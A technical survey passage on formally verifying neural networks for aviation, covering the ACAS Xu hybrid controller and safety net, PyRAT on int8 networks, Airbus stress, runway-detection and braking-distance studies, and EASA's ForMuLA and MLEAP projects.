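Guy Katz and colleagues made these networks well known among verification researchers in 2017, when they wrote ten properties to test their exact solver, Reluplex. The properties are common-sense rules about flying, and they became a standard benchmark. For example, an intruder that is close and approaching from the left should lead to a strong right turn, and a large vertical separation should never lead to a strong turn. In the PyRAT developers' own tests on 186 problems of this kind, a single pass with constrained zonotopes proved 42. With input splitting, PyRAT proved 138, refuted 47 and left one open, in 49 minutes on one processor thread.

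The ten properties leave most of the network's behaviour unspecified, and some may be wrong. When Boniol and colleagues checked them against the tables themselves, four failed for at least one previous advisory. Two of those four concern the scores, which their method does not store, so they presumably had to restate these two properties in terms of advisories. The other two are the examples above. If a network satisfies a property at a grid point where the table violates it, the network must disagree with the table there, so a proof of such a property would be evidence that the network is a bad copy of the table.

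Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, the first of the two Airbus-led studies, therefore took the tables as the requirement. They cut the input space into boxes along the grid lines. For each box B they require

decisions_network(B) ⊆ decisions_table(B)

The left side is the set of advisories the network can output anywhere in the box. The right side is the set of advisories the table gives at the corners. If every corner has "strong left", the network must output "strong left" throughout the box. If some corners have "clear of conflict" and the rest have "weak left", the network may output either anywhere in the box. In 87% of the boxes, all corners have the same advisory.

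When a box's corners agree, the verifier has to show that one cost stays below the other four, which means bounding four differences. Boxes with mixed corners are harder. At every point, each forbidden advisory must cost more than at least one permitted advisory, but which permitted advisory costs less may vary across the box. Bounds on a single difference may then fail to prove a true requirement, and the verifier has to split the box. Damour and colleagues also found that DeepPoly, the quick verifier they tried first, often failed where the costs of different advisories are close together. The difficult boxes were mostly those in which ACAS Xu orders a turn.

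### The hybrid controller

The design uses the verifier's answers to decide where the network may run:

1. Before flight, engineers run the verifier on every box.
2. They store each box without a proof, together with its part of the table. Damour and colleagues call this store the safety net.
3. In flight, a check module looks up whether the current state lies in a stored box.
4. If it does, the controller uses the table. Otherwise it runs the network.

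A state in a proved box gets an advisory that the table permits in that box, and a state in any other box gets its advisory directly from the table. The verifier does not have to be complete, because the controller treats "unknown" and "timeout" like "refuted". Each of these results takes some memory but leaves the advisories correct, so engineers can stop the verifier once the safety net is small enough to fit on board. Only a false "proved" is dangerous, so the safety argument depends on the verifier's soundness.

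Damour and colleagues tried this on a reduced problem. They set τ to zero and fixed the speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second, which they considered the worst case most of the time. This left 304,000 boxes in three dimensions. DeepPoly took 14 to 16 minutes to analyze them all, depending on the networks, and two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet, then took 48 to 63 hours on the boxes DeepPoly could not prove.

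For the Stanford networks, the list of failed boxes took up 974 kB. At 24 bytes per box, that is about 40,600 boxes, or 13% of the total. Damour and colleagues give about 4 kB for two of their own network designs, while Christensen and colleagues quote 162 kB and 39 kB from the same study. All these figures are below 1 MB, but 24 bytes hold only the coordinates of two opposite corners. Storing the costs at all eight corners would add 80 bytes per box if neighbouring boxes shared nothing, bringing the total for the Stanford networks to about 4 MB.

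Later runs, reported in the ANITI slides, covered more training methods and let both speeds vary. Each speed has 12 grid values, so 11 intervals, which multiplies the number of boxes by 121, to 36.8 million.

| Networks | Boxes | Proved | Share | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford networks | 304,000 | 254,670 | 84% | 5 days |
| Adversarial training | 304,000 | 286,023 | 94% | 17 hours |
| DEEL-LIP | 304,000 | 280,000 | 92% | 26 minutes |
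| Adversarial training | 36.8 million | 34,352,549 | 93.4% | 29 days |
| DEEL-LIP | 36.8 million | 34,173,698 | 92.9% | 3 days |

Adversarial training adds deliberately difficult examples to the training data. DEEL-LIP is a library for training networks whose outputs cannot change faster than a set rate, which makes the outputs easier to bound. Each method helped a great deal, and DEEL-LIP cut the time on the smaller problem from five days to under half an hour.

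In the larger problem, 2.4 million boxes remained "unknown", or without a proof, when the networks were adversarially trained. Storing the two corners of a five-dimensional box takes 40 bytes, so a list of these boxes would take up 97 MB, about 40 times as much as the Stanford networks. The adversarially trained networks needed 26 more days of computing than the DEEL-LIP ones and would save about 7 MB. If a quick verifier left 30% of the boxes unproved, the list would grow to about 440 MB, which is most of the flight management computer's memory. Engineers could reduce the list to 4.6 MB by storing one bit for each of the 36.8 million boxes, but they would still need the table entries, and all these figures are for τ fixed at zero.

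### PyRAT and the integer networks

In 2024 Christophe Gabreau and colleagues added PyRAT to this design. They verified networks in the form that would run on board, with weights and intermediate values stored as 8-bit integers (int8). Converting a network to these integers, called quantisation, makes it smaller and faster on simple hardware but slightly changes its outputs.

An int8 value q stands for the real number s(q − z), where s is a scale and z an offset. One neuron of a quantised layer computes

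q_out = round(M · Σ(qᵢ − zₐ)(wᵢ − z_w)) + z_out

and clips the result to the range from −128 to 127. The qᵢ are the incoming values, the wᵢ are the weights, and M combines the scales. The sum contains only integers. With 50 inputs it cannot exceed about 3.3 million, which fits easily into a 32-bit integer, so the computer makes no rounding error and gets the same result in any order of addition.

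M is usually a floating-point number, however, and the rounding step is not linear. PyRAT therefore needed a new enclosure for the conversion from floating-point numbers to integers. If every value in the range rounds to the same integer, the result is exact. For example, everything between 2.6 and 3.3 becomes 3. Otherwise PyRAT uses the fact that rounding to the nearest integer moves a number by at most 0.5:

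y = x + 0.5e

where e is a new noise symbol between −1 and 1. For x between 2.3 and 3.3, this gives a range of 1.8 to 3.8, although the only possible results are 2 and 3. As with ReLU, the zonotope is wider than a box but preserves the link between y and x.

A tiny error in the remaining floating-point step can change the rounded result by a whole unit. If the exact product is 2.5000001 and the computer gets 2.4999999, rounding gives 2 instead of 3. PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for floating-point error in these remaining operations, so its proofs are correct for the computer's arithmetic and not only for real numbers. A quantised network has few such operations, which makes this easier than for an ordinary network.

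Costs in the ACAS Xu tables can jump from 0 to 15,000 at short range. If the output layer also used int8 and had to cover that whole range, each step would be worth about 59. Advisories often have nearly equal costs close to the intruder, so several could end up with the same integer. The direction the drone turns would then depend on a tie-breaking rule, and the verifier and the onboard code would have to use the same one.

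PyRAT probably supported embedded, quantised networks only for this project at first. After VNN-COMP 2024, CEA-List's *PyRAT wins formal verification competition* still listed adapting the tool to them as future work.

### What "exact implementation" means

The 2024 study aimed for an exact implementation of the networks, meaning that the program on the aircraft would exactly match the network the engineers verified. The network itself need not agree exactly with the tables.

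*Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) explains that the draft standard's main objective for this stage is semantics preservation, which means that the trained model must keep its meaning on the final hardware. Ordinary deployment software works against this by rearranging calculations to gain speed. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, therefore distinguishes the model from its unambiguous description, the Machine Learning Model Description. The description must specify everything that affects the result, and the program must replicate it accurately.

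If the program computes exactly the function in the description, a proof about that function also holds for the program, without the safety margin that an approximate conversion needs. Integer arithmetic makes it much more realistic to match the function exactly.

PyRAT's proofs fit two steps of learning assurance. They show that the network meets its requirement over the stated part of the operational design domain, and they apply to the quantised version, which is close to the inference model. Damour and colleagues had earlier organised their broader certification argument as an assurance case, a tree of claims, each supported by evidence and stated reasoning. The case had about 120 elements, and it included possible objections, called defeaters. One robustness claim requires the applicant to identify and mitigate the situations the network cannot handle, which is done here by using the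 verifier to identify the boxes and the safety net as the mitigation.

In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022), Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues turned this kind of argument into reusable patterns based on the draft standard. They warned that parts of the patterns might have to change to conform to the final standard, and the same applies to the 2024 study.

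### Correct relative to the tables

Damour and colleagues describe their controller as giving exactly the same outputs as the tables, but their requirement is weaker. In the 13% of boxes with mixed corners, the network may output any of the corner advisories anywhere in the box. It could output "strong right" at a corner where the table gives "strong left", as long as the neighbouring boxes also permit both. This may be harmless, since the table itself changes from one advisory to the other nearby. But a claim of exact agreement would need a stricter property in those boxes, which would enlarge the safety net.

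It is also less obvious than it seems what the tables require between grid points. According to Boniol and colleagues, ACAS Xu moves each state to the nearest grid point and reads the table there. Christensen and colleagues say that the original implementations interpolate the costs between grid points. The two rules can lead to different advisories, and interpolation can even produce one that is not the best at any corner. Suppose three advisories have these costs along one edge of a box:

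| Advisory | Left corner | Midpoint, interpolated | Right corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A wins at the left corner and B at the right, but C wins in the middle. If A or B also wins at each of the other corners, the requirement forbids C, so a network that copied the interpolated table perfectly would fail. An applicant would have to decide which rule defines correct behaviour before running PyRAT, because proving that the network follows one rule does not prove that it follows the other.

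Even if the network matched the tables perfectly, this would not prove that aircraft stay apart, because the tables themselves could contain mistakes. They come from an optimisation that relied on a model of how aircraft move and how pilots or autopilots respond. The published description of the ACAS X algorithms, as quoted by the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, does not cover how the designers optimised the tables. Relying on the tables is probably acceptable for certification, because authorities have already recognised the standard that contains them, and a replacement mainly has to show that it is no worse.

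Small departures from the tables can also add up over an encounter, since each advisory changes the situation for the next. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the early networks together with the motion of the aircraft and found encounters that end in a collision. They studied the networks without a safety net, so their result supports the hybrid design. It also shows why the permitted differences in mixed boxes need checking in a full simulation. Damour and colleagues included such tests, which compare the new controller's behaviour in flight with that of the real tables.

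### The switch and the box list

The network in this design needs less trust than usual, but other parts need more. The check module decides every second whether to use the network, so an error in it could bypass all the proofs. It is ordinary software, and engineers can develop it under DO-178C. They still have to settle some awkward cases:

- A state may lie exactly on the border between a proved box and a stored one. The safe choice is the table.
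- A state may lie outside the grid altogether, where no proof applies.
- The controller converts distances and angles to a different scale before the network uses them. Rounding in this step can push a state slightly outside the box for which the proof holds, so the verifier should analyse boxes that are slightly too large.

The box list is also specific to one set of weights. If the team retrains the networks or changes the quantisation, it has to run the verifier again on all the boxes. Otherwise, the aircraft could carry a list made for an older network.

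The hybrid design affects how an applicant would have to qualify PyRAT. The verifier's answers determine the contents of a data file on the aircraft, so a false "proved" would leave out a needed box. PyRAT could therefore introduce an error as well as miss one, and an authority could reasonably compare it with a code generator and ask for one of the stricter levels of DO-330. PyRAT's developers do not mention any qualification in their account of the project.

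The team might avoid the stricter levels by producing the list with any program, freezing it, and then using a qualified verifier only to check that every box missing from the list meets the requirement.

### Rivals that need no verifier

Two studies from 2026 solve the memory problem without a verifier. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, keep the safety net but replace the proofs with exhaustive testing. In flight, their controller moves each state to the nearest grid point, so only a finite number of inputs can reach the network. They ran the networks on every grid point and stored the points where the advisory was wrong.

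Christensen and colleagues built this for two simplified open-source systems. The horizontal system needs 4.76 MiB, and its networks are correct at 99.65% of the grid points. The vertical system needs 222.83 MiB, nearly all of it for the stored errors, and its networks are correct at 97.77%. They argue that the exhaustive check meets EASA's objectives for verifying the trained model and the inference model against requirements, and that it replaces statistical estimates of generalisation because it leaves no input untested. Unlike the box proofs, this guarantee covers only the grid points and not the inputs between them.

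If the controller only evaluates grid points and only has to return the advisory, a network seems unnecessary. The horizontal system has 40 networks with 53,792 points each. A plain list with one byte per point would take 2.1 MiB, less than half the size of the safety net with its networks. For the vertical system, such a list would take 35 MiB instead of 223 MiB. Christensen and colleagues expect that a more compact format would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB, which is still more than a plain list with four bits per point.

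Boniol and colleagues compressed the advisories of the full horizontal tables without loss into binary decision diagrams, graphs that test one bit of the input at a time and merge identical branches. The five diagrams take up 1.8 to 2.8 MB each, about 12 MB in total. On four small embedded computers, an average lookup took 3 to 7 microseconds, compared with 72 to 514 for the networks. The researchers generated C code from the diagrams and checked it against every entry of the tables.

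These results weaken the case for the hybrid controller if the tables apply only at the nearest grid point. A network is easier to justify when the advisory has to follow interpolated costs or the controller needs the costs themselves. With several intruders, for example, ACAS Xu combines the costs for all of them before it picks an advisory. The diagrams can't be used for this because they contain only the winning advisory. Boniol and colleagues estimate that including the costs would take about 15 more bits.

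A network that outputs costs could handle several intruders, but the proofs in the Airbus studies would not cover that case, because they establish only which cost is lowest for a single intruder. PyRAT would have to prove that every cost the network outputs is within some distance δ of the corresponding cost in the table. Taking the minimum over several intruders does not increase this error, so the network would agree with the table whenever the best advisory leads the next best by more than 2δ. Keeping δ small would be difficult near the steep jumps in cost at short range, where Damour and colleagues found the tables hardest to learn.

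## Airbus studies of structural stress prediction and runway detection

With the ACAS Xu tables, engineers could compare the network's output with a correct answer at every grid point. Most networks that Airbus would like to use have no such tables, so someone must first decide which properties are worth proving. Airbus researchers have done this for three networks, which predict structural stress, find runways in images and estimate braking distance. They used DECOMON for the stress predictor and other tools for the runway detector and for the monotonicity of the braking-distance network.

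### A stability property for stress prediction

Maintenance programmes for aircraft structures are often based on the worst case and on the assumption that every aircraft in a fleet has had a similar flight history. Tailoring the programme to each aircraft would be cheaper, but it requires calculating the stress on each part from the loads that aircraft has sustained. The usual simulations are too slow to do this routinely. Ducoffe and colleagues therefore studied networks that take 216 loads as input and predict 81 stresses. Each has two hidden layers of 165 neurons, with about 77,000 weights and constants in total. The networks are research prototypes, less mature than those Airbus was developing for actual use.

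The property to prove is local stability. If every load changes by at most 5%, no predicted stress should change much. For a test point x and any permitted variation x′, each output fᵢ has to satisfy

|fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ 1, if |fᵢ(x)| ≤ 10

|fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ 0.05·|fᵢ(x)|, otherwise

The researchers call this the "bow tie", after the shape of the permitted region plotted against the predicted stress. The region is flat in the middle and widens on either side. The flat middle is necessary because a 5% margin would allow almost no error when the stress is close to zero.

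Airbus's experts on aircraft structures helped set the numbers, which are the same for all 81 outputs. A predicted stress of 10 may move by 1, but a stress just above 10 may move by only 0.5, and the allowance doesn't return to 1 until the stress reaches 20. The networks almost never broke the rule in the knot, probably partly because the allowance there is generous.

### What each stage settled

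Before this study, Airbus assessed stability by sampling random variations around a point, which covers very little of a 216-dimensional space. Ducoffe and colleagues replaced the sampling with the three-stage chain that became Airobas and ran it on 1,000 test points chosen to represent the operating domain.

The attack stage uses projected gradient descent. It starts from the test point, moves the loads a small step in the direction that changes a chosen output fastest, pulls any load that has left its 5% range back inside, and repeats this 20 times. It can attack each output twice, once upwards and once downwards. These are the results of all three stages for a network trained for 2 epochs (passes through the training data) and another trained for 500:

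| Stage | Result | 2 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Unstable | 442 points in 10.7 s | 448 points in 11.5 s |
| DECOMON | Stable | 554 points in 2.0 s | 529 points in 1.9 s |
| Exact solver | Stable | 4 points in 3.9 s | 23 points in 307 s |

The chain settled every point on an Apple laptop processor, and the solver never reached its limit of 300 seconds per point. For the longer-trained network, the solver handled 2.3% of the points but took 96% of the total time.

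Ducoffe and colleagues also timed the solver with one or both of the cheap stages removed:

| Stages | 2 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solver alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |
| DECOMON, then solver | 267 s | 827 s |
| Attack, then solver | 19.8 s | 580 s |
| Attack, DECOMON, then solver | 16.6 s | 320 s |

The full chain was 16 times faster than the solver alone on the lightly trained network and 3.4 times faster on the other. Most of the gain came from the attack, because without it the solver has to find a counterexample for each of the roughly 440 unstable points, and DECOMON can't help with those.

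DECOMON cut the time from 580 to 320 seconds on the 500-epoch network but saved only about three seconds on the 2-epoch network. The saving was small there because the exact stage computes its own interval bounds before calling Gurobi, and those had already settled all but four of the stable points. More training made the networks harder to bound, so DECOMON probably saves more time on networks trained to a useful accuracy than the 2-epoch result suggests.

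The solver found no unstable point that the attack had missed, so the attack alone would have sorted all 1,000 points correctly in 11 seconds. Without the solver, however, an engineer could not have known that the sorting was correct. Ducoffe and colleagues expect that they may need stronger attacks as the networks become more stable.

### Why nearly half the points failed

The failure rate of about 45% did not improve with longer training. A point fails if any one of its 81 outputs can leave the bow tie, so if the outputs failed independently, a failure rate of only 0.74% for each would produce 45% overall. The failures are in fact concentrated in certain outputs. In the November 2024 slides, Ducoffe describes about 40% of the outputs as problematic and the rest as naturally robust.

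Some of the failures may also be caused by the property itself. In a structure that responds linearly, each stress is a weighted sum of the loads. Suppose one load contributes 100 to a stress and another contributes −60, for a total of 40. If the first load rises by 5% and the second falls by 5%, the stress becomes 105 − 57 = 48, a change of 20%, while the bow tie allows only 5%. Even a network that reproduced the physics perfectly would fail here and wherever else large loads partly cancel. Ducoffe and colleagues do not discuss this case, but they conclude that looser limits are worth investigating.

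Engineers could find out how much of the 45% has this cause by running the counterexamples through the original simulation. Every failure comes with one, a specific set of 216 loads. If the simulated stress also moves by more than the bow tie allows, the property is wrong rather than the network. The same test might expose counterexamples that no aircraft could experience, since the property lets all 216 loads vary independently and real loads tend to move together.

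Where the problem lies in the network itself, the method identified the weak outputs, and Airbus used that information to change the training. One approach adds attacked inputs to the training data, with either the correct stress for the original input or the network's own prediction clipped to the permitted range as the target. Airbus also tried certified training with DECOMON on separate single-output networks for the five worst outputs, with the modest gains described earlier. In the 2024 slides, Ducoffe still put the share of stable points for the current models at only about 40% and called for a better balance between accuracy and stability.

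As certification evidence, the results cover only loads within 5% of the 1,000 test points, and engineers cannot fill a 216-dimensional domain with boxes as they did for ACAS Xu. Airbus could instead run the chain on each set of loads an aircraft records, since those are the inputs that matter, and use the slow simulation when the prediction is unstable. The chain takes about a third of a second on average for the 500-epoch network. This approach could work for maintenance, unlike flight control, because nobody needs the answer within a second. With these prototypes, however, the simulation would have to handle nearly half the cases.

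### From box edges to overlap

Images are harder because the requirement is further from anything a verifier can compute. A camera-based landing system needs the aircraft's position relative to the runway. In a design by the company Daedalean, one network draws a box around the runway, and a second network looks at the cropped image and locates the runway's four corners. Cohen and colleagues, at Airbus and ONERA, studied the first step. They required the predicted box to keep an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5 with the true box under every permitted disturbance of the image:

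IoU = overlap / (predicted area + true area − overlap)

Given a set of disturbed images, a verifier returns an interval for each of the four edges of the predicted box. Suppose the true box runs from 0 to 10 in both directions, and the verifier shows that each predicted edge is within 1 of the true one. The obvious next step is to put these intervals through the formula one operation at a time. The overlap then lies between 8 × 8 = 64 and 100, and the predicted area between 64 and 12 × 12 = 144. The lowest possible IoU seems to be

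64 / (144 + 100 − 64) = 0.36

which fails. But only the smallest predicted box has an overlap of 64 and only the largest has an area of 144, so no single box gives this result.

Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by studying how the IoU changes with each edge. It falls whenever an edge moves away from its true position, regardless of where the other edges are. The box with the lowest IoU therefore has every edge at one end of its interval, which leaves 16 boxes to check. In the example, this is the smallest box, with an IoU of 64/100 = 0.64, so the property holds. If the intervals are so wide that the left edge could pass the right one, the lower bound is 0.

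This bound is exact for the given intervals, and computing it takes negligible time compared with bounding the network. It can still be too pessimistic about the network itself, because the intervals may be loose and because they treat the four edges as independent.

### How much disturbance the runway detector tolerates

Cohen and colleagues computed the edge intervals with Auto-LiRPA, an open-source library by Xu and colleagues. They name DECOMON as an alternative. Both libraries implement CROWN, but the published results are not evidence about DECOMON's code.

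The test images came from LARD, a dataset of runway images that Airbus researchers helped to create. The researchers chose 40 synthetic views of Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, between 0.33 and 1.08 nautical miles from the runway, and resized them to 256 by 256 pixels. The detector was a small network with three convolutional layers that outputs a single box. The study covered three disturbances:

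- White noise changes each pixel independently, up to a limit.
- Brightness adds the same amount to every pixel.
- Contrast multiplies every pixel by the same factor.

The table gives the share of boxes proved stable with CROWN, using either the operation-by-operation bound on the IoU or the exact one:

| Disturbance | Size | Operation by operation | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
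| White noise | 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| Contrast | 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

The exact bound and the method used to bound the network both make a large difference. When the researchers replaced CROWN with plain interval propagation, they could not prove any box stable.

However, the disturbances are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one brightness level of an ordinary 8-bit image is about 0.004. White noise of 0.0004 is a tenth of that, too small for such an image to record. The brightness results are more meaningful, since 0.008 is about two levels, but a passing cloud changes the light by far more. White noise is harder to handle because it has nearly 200,000 independent values.

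The number of images is also unclear. The percentages for noise and brightness are all multiples of 1/36, so four of the 40 images seem to be missing, perhaps because the detector was already wrong on them. The percentages for contrast fit 97 images. An applicant would have to explain both numbers to an authority.

Cohen and colleagues found low IoU bounds far from the runway and concluded that the network was least stable there. In these small images, the true boxes cover between 70 and 706 pixels. If a box is 7 by 10 pixels and every predicted edge is one pixel too far in, the IoU is 40/70 = 0.57, and at two pixels it is 18/70 = 0.26. The verifier therefore has to locate each edge of a distant runway to within about a pixel. The low bounds alone don't establish that the network is unstable, but an attack stage like the one in the stress study could have shown which cases were real instability.

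The researchers also made a rough estimate for the whole landing pipeline, using 2023 results from Panagiotis Kouvaros and colleagues for a network that locates key points on the runway. This second network was stable on all test images only for white noise up to 0.00000001, compared with 0.0002 for the first network, so the smaller figure applies to the whole pipeline. Even that figure is optimistic, because when the first network's predicted box moves, the second network receives a different crop of the image, which a proof about pixel noise does not cover.

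### Newer work on runway detection

IoU may be the wrong measure for this pipeline. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), a study supported by ANITI, notes that position estimates become unreliable when fewer than three runway corners are visible. A box can have a high IoU and still cut off a corner, so the study also requires the predicted box to contain the whole true box. To achieve this, it uses conformal prediction, which widens each box by a margin calculated from past errors so that the box covers the runway with a chosen probability.

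A verifier could easily check the coverage requirement. Given intervals for the four edges, it would need only four comparisons to confirm that the box always contains the runway. In the example above, where each edge may be off by 1, the system could ensure this by enlarging every predicted box by 1 on each side. The largest enlarged box would measure 14 by 14, with an IoU of 100/196 = 0.51, so it would narrowly meet the other requirement as well.

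Another weakness was the small detector. Practical detectors such as YOLO predict many candidate boxes, each by adjusting a preset "anchor" box, and then choose among them. *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026) verified versions of three such detectors, SSD, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, on runway images, including images from LARD. The researchers are at the company Safe Intelligence and Imperial College London, not Airbus, but they build on Cohen and colleagues' analysis of how the IoU changes.

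Their main improvement is to compute the worst IoU from the anchor adjustments instead of from independent edges. Suppose a detector correctly predicts that a runway is 10 wide and 10 high but may misplace its centre by up to 1 horizontally and vertically. Each edge may then be off by 1, as before, but opposite edges always move together. The worst overlap is 9 × 9 = 81 and the worst IoU is 81/119 = 0.68, compared with 0.64 for independent edges. Combined with branch and bound, the method can also show that a detector is unstable. In one case, Brückner and colleagues found a disturbed image on which YOLOv3's IoU fell from 0.89 to 0.11.

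The researchers still made compromises. They replaced the max-pooling layers with averaging, which is linear and easier to verify, and tested 50 correctly classified images from each dataset. They also considered only images with a single object, so the proofs would not cover an airport with parallel runways.

Airbus's A³ unit also supported *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), in which the system estimates its own uncertainty during the approach. This addresses conditions that cannot be expressed as a range of values for each pixel, but it gives no guarantee in advance. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024), another case study of interest to Airbus, applied formal verification to a network that classifies objects during taxiing. It notes that most verification so far deals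 with specific local disturbances, whereas EASA's AI roadmap stresses the need for more general guarantees.

### Worse brakes, longer distance

The braking-distance study does provide a guarantee over a whole domain. In *Formal Monotony Analysis of Neural Networks with Mixed Inputs*, Vidot, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022) tested whether the predicted distance never falls when the brakes get worse. The network is small, with 30 and 29 neurons in its two hidden layers. It has 15 inputs, of which 13 are discrete and ten describe the brakes.

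An aircraft in this study has four brakes, each in one of five modes. Airbus's experts ranked the modes from best to worst as normal, altered, emergency, burst and released. One state of the four brakes is worse than another if no brake is in a better mode and at least one is in a worse mode. The inputs record only how many brakes on each side are in each mode, which leaves 225 distinguishable states and 10,800 pairs to compare.

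The method puts two copies of the network into one mixed-integer program. Both copies get the same inputs except for the brake state, which is worse in the second copy. For each pair of brake states and each cell of the remaining inputs, the solver first checks whether the second copy's distance can be shorter than the first's. If it can't, the property holds throughout the cell. If it can, the solver checks whether the second distance can also be equal or longer. If it can't, the network violates the property everywhere in the cell. Otherwise, the network violates it only in parts of the cell.

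Counting the cells where the network is wrong everywhere gives a lower bound on the size of the problem, and adding the mixed cells gives an upper bound. The researchers then split the mixed cells and repeat. In his thesis, Vidot (2022), in *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique*, lists the bounds for five rounds:

| Round | Cells in the full partition | Lower bound | Upper bound |
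|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,800 | 0.03% | 11.57% |
| 2 | 259,200 | 0.45% | 4.11% |
| 3 | 6.48 million | 1.12% | 1.95% |
| 4 | 25.9 million | 1.29% | 1.72% |
| 5 | 103.7 million | 1.39% | 1.61% |

The network therefore breaks the rule in between 1.39% and 1.61% of the space. Every cell has the same weight, so a comparison between two states with several burst brakes counts as much as one between normal brakes and a single altered one. The share of landings in which the network is wrong could therefore be higher or lower, depending on whether the violations are concentrated in common situations or in ones that almost never occur. An applicant would need to find out which, and the method helps by giving the location of every bad cell.

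The solver was Gurobi. This analysis did not use DECOMON, although Airbus's over-estimation proofs for braking distance did. Linear bounds could probably speed up the monotonicity analysis as they did the stress study. A cell is safe if a lower bound on the difference between the two distances is zero or more, and the network is wrong throughout the cell if an upper bound is negative, so only the remaining cells would need the solver.

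A designer could avoid the analysis by building a network that is monotonic by construction, but a table in Ducoffe's 2022 slides suggests that this greatly reduces accuracy. A network that was monotonic by construction and trained to give guaranteed over-estimates had a root mean square error of 445.7, against 3.3 for an ordinary network. Part of the increase comes from the over-estimation, since adding 300 to the training distances of an ordinary network raised its error to 302.6. Vidot argues that a network may break the monotonicity rule in some areas if the system around it prevents any unsafe result, for example by switching to a conventional function in those areas. The safety net for ACAS Xu follows the same reasoning.

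### How close each property is to a requirement

Monotonicity is the property closest to a requirement that an engineer would write even if the estimator were a table or a formula. A pilot or a certification authority can understand the rule that worse brakes must not shorten the predicted distance. Engineers need judgement only to rank the brake modes. In *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*, Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024) consider monotonicity a case where future regulations may make formal verification mandatory.

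The bow tie is based on an equally sensible idea, that similar loads should cause similar stresses. But this idea does not specify how similar the loads and stresses should be, and the 5% limits on them can conflict with the physics. A limit derived from the simulation's sensitivity to each load would be easier to defend.

The runway detector must keep the error in the aircraft's position below a maximum. An IoU of 0.5 is a common threshold in image recognition, but nobody has shown that it keeps the position error within any particular limit. Cohen and colleagues leave open from what distance the detector should be stable and what threshold it should meet.

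## EASA-related studies: ForMuLA and MLEAP

In the Airbus studies, the researchers and their in-house experts decided which properties to prove and how strict to make them. EASA took part in two projects that started from its own objectives instead. It worked with the American avionics maker Collins Aerospace on ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), and they published their report in April 2023. MLEAP was a research contract that EASA lists at €1,457,400 for the period from May 2022 to May 2024. According to Numalis' *MLEAP project*, LNE handled data, Airbus Protect generalisation, and Numalis, the maker of Saimple, robustness.

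### Stability and robustness in EASA's sense

EASA distinguishes stability from robustness, though verification researchers often call both robustness. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a set of slides from Collins, describes stability as the response to small disturbances around the training data, and robustness as the response to inputs near the edge of the operational design domain. The local robustness that verifiers usually prove is therefore closer to what EASA calls stability.

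EASA's concept paper on AI has separate objectives for the two. In slides for the project's closing event, EASA (2024) assigned four objectives to the part of MLEAP that Numalis led. Under LM-02, the applicant has to set metrics and acceptable levels for stability and robustness. The table lists the other three, with the methods recommended in the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the project's final report:

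| Objective | What the applicant has to do | Recommended methods |
|---|---|---|
| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm | Statistical |
| LM-12 | Verify the stability of the trained model | Formal |
| LM-13 | Verify the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions | Statistical or empirical |

Statistical methods measure performance on many samples, and empirical methods rely on field trials and human judgement. The consortium therefore recommends verifiers for only one of the three objectives.

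A verifier cannot check LM-11 because it concerns the training process. If a team removes a few training examples and retrains, the new network should behave much like the old one. A verifier analyses one network with fixed weights and cannot predict what retraining would produce. When EASA announced the ForMuLA report, it said the project addressed the stability of both the learning algorithm and the trained model. A year later, the MLEAP Consortium marked LM-11 as "not applicable" for every formal method and tool it considered.

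### ForMuLA's bearing-life estimator

Collins supplied a convolutional network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate, so an error would not directly endanger a flight. The network's input is a time window of condition indicators, quantities that describe the bearing's health.

Cofer lists stability, robustness and monotonicity as the properties verified in ForMuLA. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, a paper by Collins researchers on the same kind of network, explain how to put stability and monotonicity into a form that a verifier can handle. A stability requirement for the whole domain has the general form

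|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε whenever x and x′ differ by at most δ

Both x and x′ can be anywhere in the domain, so the verifier would have to reason about two copies of the network at once. Kirov and colleagues replaced this global property with many local ones, each defined at a point xᵢ from the test data. The network's output at xᵢ is a known number, so the requirement becomes a pair of simple limits on a single copy:

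f(xᵢ) − ε ≤ f(x′) ≤ f(xᵢ) + ε

This is the same kind of property as Airbus's "bow tie" for structural stress.

In the paper, monotonicity concerns the sequence of values an indicator takes over the time window. Such a property might require that the network not predict a longer life when a vibration indicator rises faster across the window.

The local proofs establish the global property only if the test points are dense enough. If every input lay within δ of some test point, the outputs for two inputs within δ of the same point could differ by at most 2ε. An input made up of several indicators over time probably has too many dimensions for this. Kirov and colleagues call their set of local properties representative, but they leave empirical evidence for this claim and a mathematical bound on the gap to future work.

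Their method first uses abstract interpretation to try to prove each local property, then simulation to search for counterexamples. It resembles Airobas but has no exact solver, so some properties can remain undecided.

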